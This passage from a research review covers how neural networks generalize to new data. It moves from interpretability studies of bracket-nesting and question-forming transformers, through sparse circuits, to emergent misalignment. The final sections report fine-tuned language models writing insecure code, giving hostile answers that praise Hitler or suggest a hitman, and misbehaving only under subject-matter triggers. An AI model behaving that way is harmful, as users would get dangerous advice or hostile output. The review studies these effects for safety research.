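For random held-out models, the training recipe gave a better forecast than the model's internals did. This supports the first claim, but forecasting from the recipe requires having already trained many models with it and tested them on the new strings.

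In the last column, the forecaster has no examples of models with the same depth and weight decay. The recipe can't help much here, since all the models being ranked share those two settings and differ only in their number of heads, which didn't affect the rule. But looking inside is most desirable in this situation, when several models from one recipe may have learned different things. A value of 0.73 means the head carries some information, but far too little to rely on for a single model.

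The five general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical head. They include the largest attention weight and the average position of the attention, and they ignore nesting. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the forecast from them. The internals therefore predict the rule, but it isn't clear that a person needs to understand them for the forecast to work.

### Heads that work against the rule they forecast

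A head could predict nesting without helping the model follow it. To test for this, Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention weights with equal weights on all available symbols, which removes any tracking of violations. They compared each model's score on the new strings before and after the change.

Scores fell for models with a violation-detecting head, as one would expect if the head supports the nesting rule. They rose for models with a sign-matching head, so removing the pattern made those models follow the nesting rule more closely. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, as did replacing each head's weights with their average over the test set.

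A difference in method weakens this contrast between prediction and cause. The team classified the heads here by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas the forecasts use heads classified on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. When the team sorted the models by their heads' behaviour on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns tended to lower the score for both types. Some heads do suppress the rule they are associated with, but the heads used in the forecasts mostly don't.

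The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but fail elsewhere. A head being unnecessary on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that it will be unnecessary after a shift.

### Turning statements into questions

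Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule) to the front. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

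All 79 models had the same architecture and settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so the training setup could not help predict how each would handle new sentences. The team looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 models. Of those 59, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that did so had such a head.

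These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models followed the hierarchical rule. Always predicting that rule would therefore be right 67% of the time, and predicting from the head would be only slightly better, at 57 models, or 72%. One likely reason is that the main auxiliary is also the *first* auxiliary in every familiar sentence, so a head that only finds the first one would also qualify. The bracket heads don't have this problem, because familiar strings contain violations. Removing the heads in the question models changed their behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

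Some models may not have settled on a rule at all. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained question models from 50 random seeds and measured accuracy on the new sentences every 2,000 steps. They summarize how much a run fluctuates by its total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big|\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\big|$$

where $T$ is the set of checkpoints. A run that stays at 0% has a total variation of zero, and one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were stable for every seed, but accuracy on new sentences swung widely in some runs. The stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, so each had committed to one of the rules.

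The training data strongly affected which rule the models learned. Besides forming questions, the models copied statements, some with a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When none of the copied statements had such a clause, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When nearly all of them did, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, more runs were unstable, and the stable ones split between the two rules.

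Qin and colleagues also found that the variety of sentence structures among the copied statements mattered. With fewer than five distinct structures, training was stable but the models memorized, applying the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With about 5 to 20, many runs fluctuated, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on a rule. Choosing the data therefore made the rule more predictable than weight decay did in the bracket models, but it requires knowing which examples favour which rule.

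Li and colleagues followed the same training procedure and examined each question model once, after 300,000 steps. Some of their wrong forecasts may come from models that had not settled on one rule by then. A network can also contain both rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) searches a single network for subnetworks that follow one rule or the other, and Qin and colleagues cite it as showing that the two can coexist and compete during training. In such a network, finding the structure for one rule would not show which rule controls the output.

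### Forecasting individual errors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that the internal features that best predict a model's errors after a shift are those that cause its answers. This seems to conflict with the bracket results. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, on five tasks, one of which asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds.

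Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works in three steps:

1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the model's activity that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. Swapping this part between two prompts should change the answer as the correct algorithm implies.
2. For a new prompt, copy the same part of the activity into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
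3. Count how often the resulting answers are the ones the algorithm implies. A high count forecasts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

The price task compares the methods when the currency format changes. Each score is again the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

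| Basis of the forecast | Familiar prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the last word of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the causal feature | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The two probes did equally well on familiar prompts, so a developer could not have predicted from those results that the first would fail. Causal features helped, but most of the advantage in this case came from the simulation procedure. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten shifts across the five tasks. Its advantage was smaller on tasks that mainly require recalling facts, where researchers know little about the algorithm the model uses.

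Huang and colleagues run the model on each new prompt and predict whether its answer is right, while Li and colleagues use only familiar data to predict which rule the model will follow on inputs it hasn't seen. A feature that merely accompanies a rule across many models can help predict which rule a model will follow, but predicting whether a particular answer is right requires a feature that helps produce that answer. Huang and colleagues also need to know the correct algorithm beforehand, so their method is better suited to detecting when a known mechanism breaks down than to discovering an unexpected rule.

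### Training for sparse circuits

Researchers can also train networks to be readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a simple task, which they called a circuit. At the same training loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

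One circuit determines whether a model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten symbols has an average of 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list of the same length with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with two.

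The circuit implies that the model will make two mistakes. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model should mistake a flat list for a nested one. A long nested list lowers the average, to 0.05 if it has 40 symbols, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested the model on both kinds of input, and it made both mistakes. This is the clearest case of a person reading a network's structure and correctly predicting how it will fail on new inputs.

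It is also a favourable case, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each. The second mistake also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so sparsity made the flaw easier to find but didn't remove it. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the team doesn't expect to train frontier models this way.

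It matters that the forecast is tested on the whole model, because a readable extract can mislead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) built simplified versions of transformers trained on nested brackets and on code. These versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on new data. In some cases only the original generalized, and in others only the simplified version did.

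A circuit may also not be unique. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and sparse versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs. The two versions seemed to rely on mostly the same attention heads when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random. Two observers could therefore infer different mechanisms from the same model and make different predictions.

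Sparsity can also accompany better accuracy on shifted data. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removes weights that seem useful only for particular kinds of training image, then tests the networks on kinds not used in training. On a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a network with 40% of its weights removed was almost as accurate as the best dense method. But the method uses information about the training domains to choose which weights to remove, so the result does not show that sparsity itself helps, or that the learned rule is easier to read.

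### Networks built from modules

Modular networks process different parts of the input in separate channels, which might make each channel's function easier to identify. Rossigneux (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, found that sparse training produced modules that work independently, while dense training produced specialized modules that depend on each other.

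Ordinary weight decay does not create this structure. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to apply four unrelated functions to four inputs. With weight decay, the networks mixed the inputs together and separated them again later. A different penalty produced four separate channels:

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,h_j^2$$

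where $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is its connection to unit $i$ in the next layer. Mixing the channels raises this penalty but need not raise ordinary weight decay. The amount of data needed to find the channels grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

To test behaviour on new data, Qian and colleagues built the modules in by hand. The network had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

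$$f(x_1,x_2) = e^{-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)}$$

but the training data included only points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign. One module received $x_1$, another received $x_2$, and later layers combined their outputs. The modular network usually extended the bell correctly to points with opposite signs, while a fully connected network did much worse there.

For two or three of the 20 random seeds, however, the modular network learned a different solution. In its simplest form, each module squares its input but keeps the sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. At (0.5, 0.5), the modules give 0.25 and 0.25, and the output is $e^{-2(0.5)}$, or 0.37, which is correct. At (0.5, −0.5), they give 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel, so the output is 1 instead of 0.37.

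The modular design therefore narrowed the range of rules but still left more than one. It may also have made the remaining rules easy to tell apart. Each input takes both positive and negative values in training, so a plot of one module's output against its input would show a U-shaped curve for the correct rule and a steadily rising or falling curve for the other. Qian and colleagues plotted module outputs and found the U shape in a network that generalized correctly, but they did not use such plots to predict which networks would fail.

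No published study appears to have trained sparse or modular networks on data that fit two rules and then tested whether people could predict the learned rule more accurately than they could for ordinary networks. Repeating the bracket experiment with most of the weights held at zero would test this directly. The spread of scores across random seeds would show whether sparsity narrows the range of rules the networks learn, and predictions made from familiar strings alone would show whether sparsity makes each network's rule easier to read.

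## Why narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour in language models

The bracket models learned their rules from random starting weights. A large language model already has many concepts when a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset). Fine-tuning can then change behaviour that does not appear in the new data.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. The newer GPT-4.1, after the same kind of fine-tuning, gave misaligned answers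 about 50% of the time.

This effect is called emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice also produces it. One training example recommends vinegar for a child who has swallowed bleach. Models fine-tuned on narrow data of this kind have suggested a hitman to someone who is tired of their husband. If every training question is medical, "give harmful answers to medical questions" and "give harmful answers" both fit the data, and training often produces something close to the second.

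Few researchers seem to have expected this. Before publishing the insecure-code results, the team gave researchers who had not seen them a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real results, which participants rated as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, a member of the team, described the survey in posts that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Evans doesn't say in the posts how many people took part, and rating surprise is not quite the same as making a forecast, but the survey is better evidence than anyone's recollection of what they would have guessed.

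### Training a model to stay narrow

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) describes the survey as pre-registered and reports that the experts failed to predict the result. To find out why training favours the broad rule, Soligo and colleagues needed a model that had learned only the narrow one.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that answered medical questions badly about 60% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that misbehaved only on medical questions. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

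What worked was a direct penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's on good and bad answers in other domains, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a model can learn the narrow rule. With a smaller $\lambda$, some models also appeared narrow but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the fine-tuned parameters.

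The team compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning, each applied at the middle layer of a 48-layer model. The first trains a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two use a smaller and a larger version of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a compact correction to them.

First they multiplied each solution's parameters by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each overall size, or norm. The general solution reached a lower best loss than the narrow one, typically with a smaller norm.

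Next they added noise to the parameters $x$:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

The noise $y$ is perpendicular to the original parameters $x$. If both have the same norm, the perturbed parameters $x'$ have that norm too, so the noise rotates the parameters without enlarging them. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, $x' = 0.8x + 0.6y$. At every noise level, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution. This is a kind of flatness test, and the flatter solution misbehaves more widely, which is another reason not to treat flat minima as a sign of good behaviour on new data.

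Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models returned to general misalignment.

The loss comparison is somewhat biased against the narrow solution. Training with a penalty has to both fit the medical data and keep the penalty low, so we would expect it to fit the data less well even if an equally good narrow solution existed. The last test partly addresses this. Once the penalty was removed, training could have moved the parameters to a better narrow solution, but it moved them to the general one.

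In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a different method to look for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general behaviour than the other. On their larger test sets, the biggest behavioural advantage in such a pair was about four points out of 100. Lower training loss generally went with more misalignment. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, though changing the schedule is a fairly limited way to search.

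### Simple in its parameters

The general solution is simple in parameter space because a small, noise-tolerant change to the parameters is enough to produce it. This is different from having a geometrically simple decision boundary. Soligo and colleagues did not measure margins or boundary curvature, so their results are not evidence that a flat or smooth decision boundary leads to any particular behaviour.

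It is also unclear why training favours the smaller change. Weight decay penalizes large parameters and affected which rule the bracket models learned, so it may be a cause. But the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that removing weight decay did not alter the course of misalignment during training on insecure code. The default weight decay was only 0.01, so this doesn't rule out an effect at higher values.

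The bias towards the general solution may come from what the model learned before fine-tuning. At the same norm, the general solution changed predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did, which suggests that pretraining had already produced an efficient representation of something like "harmful". Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, so safety training can't be the only source.

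### The cost of an imperfect "if medical" test

One hypothesis for the difference in loss is that a model following a narrow rule has to classify each question as medical or not, and sometimes gets it wrong. The training loss is again $-\ln p$ for an answer to which the model gives probability $p$, so a few answers given very low probability can add more to the loss than many given high probability.

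Suppose a narrow model recognizes 95% of medical questions and gives the harmful training answer a probability of 0.99 on those, but only 0.01 on the rest. A general model skips the test and always gives the harmful answer 0.90. (All of these numbers are made up.)

| Rule | Recognized questions (95%) | Missed questions (5%) | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful if medical | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.240 |
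| Always harmful | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The narrow model gives the training answers a higher probability on average than the general model does, yet its loss is more than twice as high. To match the general model, it could miss at most about 2% of medical questions.

The loss can be higher even if the model never misclassifies a question outright. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95% sure it is medical might average its predictions for the two cases. If it gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.90 when it treats the question as medical and 0.01 otherwise, the weighted average is 0.856 and the loss is 0.156, still above the 0.105 for a probability of 0.90.

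Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis directly. It implies that a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice the less medical a question seems, which would be easy to check. A good objection is that language models recognize medical questions very well, and a model could treat borderline ones as medical. That would remove most of the disadvantage of a narrow rule, but it would not change how the model answers questions about dinner parties or world government. The hypothesis therefore explains why the learned rule would extend to dentistry better than it explains why a model would praise Hitler.

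Adding benign data can also favour the narrow model. In the example above, suppose some training questions come from other subjects and have good answers. The general model gives those answers a probability of 0.01, while the narrow model misjudges 5% of them, as before. The narrow model then has the lower loss once about 3% of the data are benign.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, because the model had learned to misbehave more often when prompts resembled the coding data.

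They also trained models on recipes in which fish dishes contained poison and other dishes did not. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The two kinds of recipe had the same format, so the misaligned answers depended on subject matter.

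The loss argument alone doesn't explain the results from Soligo and colleagues' own mixtures. Five sixths of the data were good advice, so the general rule should have produced far too high a loss for training to favour it, yet the model was still broadly misaligned. Their model was much smaller than GPT-4o, and perhaps it could not separate the subjects cleanly, or perhaps the general solution is so easy to reach that training finds it first. Training models of several sizes on the same mixtures would help to decide between these explanations.

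### How general is the general solution?

Fine-tuning on harmful data does not make a model respond harmfully to every prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that its effects spread like those of other fine-tuning, most strongly to prompts that the model already represents as similar to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from real chatbot users, and measured how far each user prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

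The correlation for single prompts is probably weaker, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result for the best layer. Even so, the correlation is evidence against the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil persona. When they instead instructed ordinary models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance. A fully unconditional rule wouldn't make harmfulness decline with distance either. The models seem to learn something between the two rules in the example.

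The format of the data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, and found that misalignment was 52.5% lower on average in the code format. An account based on how efficiently a model represents harmfulness would need to explain why the same harmful content has such different effects in different formats.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is one general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets learned nearly the same direction in their internal activity, with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Li, Dai and colleagues studied a different model, Olmo, and found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model fine-tuned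 on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

Fine-tuned models may still share some structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their link to misalignment and found that three of the top five heads were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. This could be true even if the models use different directions, since the same head can write different directions. But efficiency measured for medical advice may not carry over to insecure code.

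### Artefacts in the evidence

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, bad advice misaligned the model again, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that a sudden turn in the fine-tuned weights marks the start of misalignment.

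Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their title overstates their results. The results apply mainly to experiments on reversing emergent misalignment, but they suggest checking whether answer length or style also affects comparisons between narrow and general solutions.

The usual measurement is also crude. Most studies ask a handful of questions, have another language model score the answers, and report the share that score below a cutoff. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They applied it to eight models and 13 datasets, and for each model left out items on the subject of its training data. Models with nearly the same rate on the usual questions often misbehaved in quite different ways.

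The control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the misalignment comes from the harmful answers. But a general solution that takes different forms in different models is harder to describe as one simple rule. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment an open question.

### Prediction or hindsight?

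The explanation from simplicity came after the result. Researchers already knew the argument that training favours simple functions, but it did not lead those surveyed to expect emergent misalignment. Described in words, "write insecure code" seems about as simple as "be harmful", so an informal judgement of simplicity could have supported a forecast of either narrow or broad misbehaviour.

The measurements of norm and noise are more precise, but the team made them after seeing which solution training tended to produce. In slides from November 2025, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not validated them as predictors. Researchers can use the measures only after training both solutions, and they have to think of the general solution before they can train it.

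Forecasts from activity before fine-tuning come closer to real prediction. The distance measure of Li, Dai and colleagues needs only the original model and the prompts, apart from the choice of layer. However, it ranks prompts by how badly they will be affected and does not predict whether a dataset will cause broad misalignment at all. Adding a random word fragment to a prompt can also greatly change how harmful the answer is, and distance hardly predicts those changes. A direction fitted to the scores of already misaligned models does better, but it requires outcomes for other prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' forecasts from earlier activity also require such outcomes, and they explain 20% to 50% of the variation between questions.

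*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in a small synthetic dataset, misalignment spread further from tasks the aligned model had learned well than from those it had learned less reliably. A developer could measure how well a model has learned a task before any harmful fine-tuning, but we don't yet know whether the pattern holds for real tasks.

A fair test of simplicity would use new datasets, some of them harmless. For each one, researchers would train a narrow and a general solution, then record which has the lower loss at the same norm and which tolerates more noise. They would use these results to publish a prediction of whether ordinary fine-tuning will produce narrow or broad changes before running it. The most informative datasets would be those where the narrow solution does better on both measures. If ordinary fine-tuning still produced broad changes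 on those datasets, that would be evidence against the efficiency explanation.
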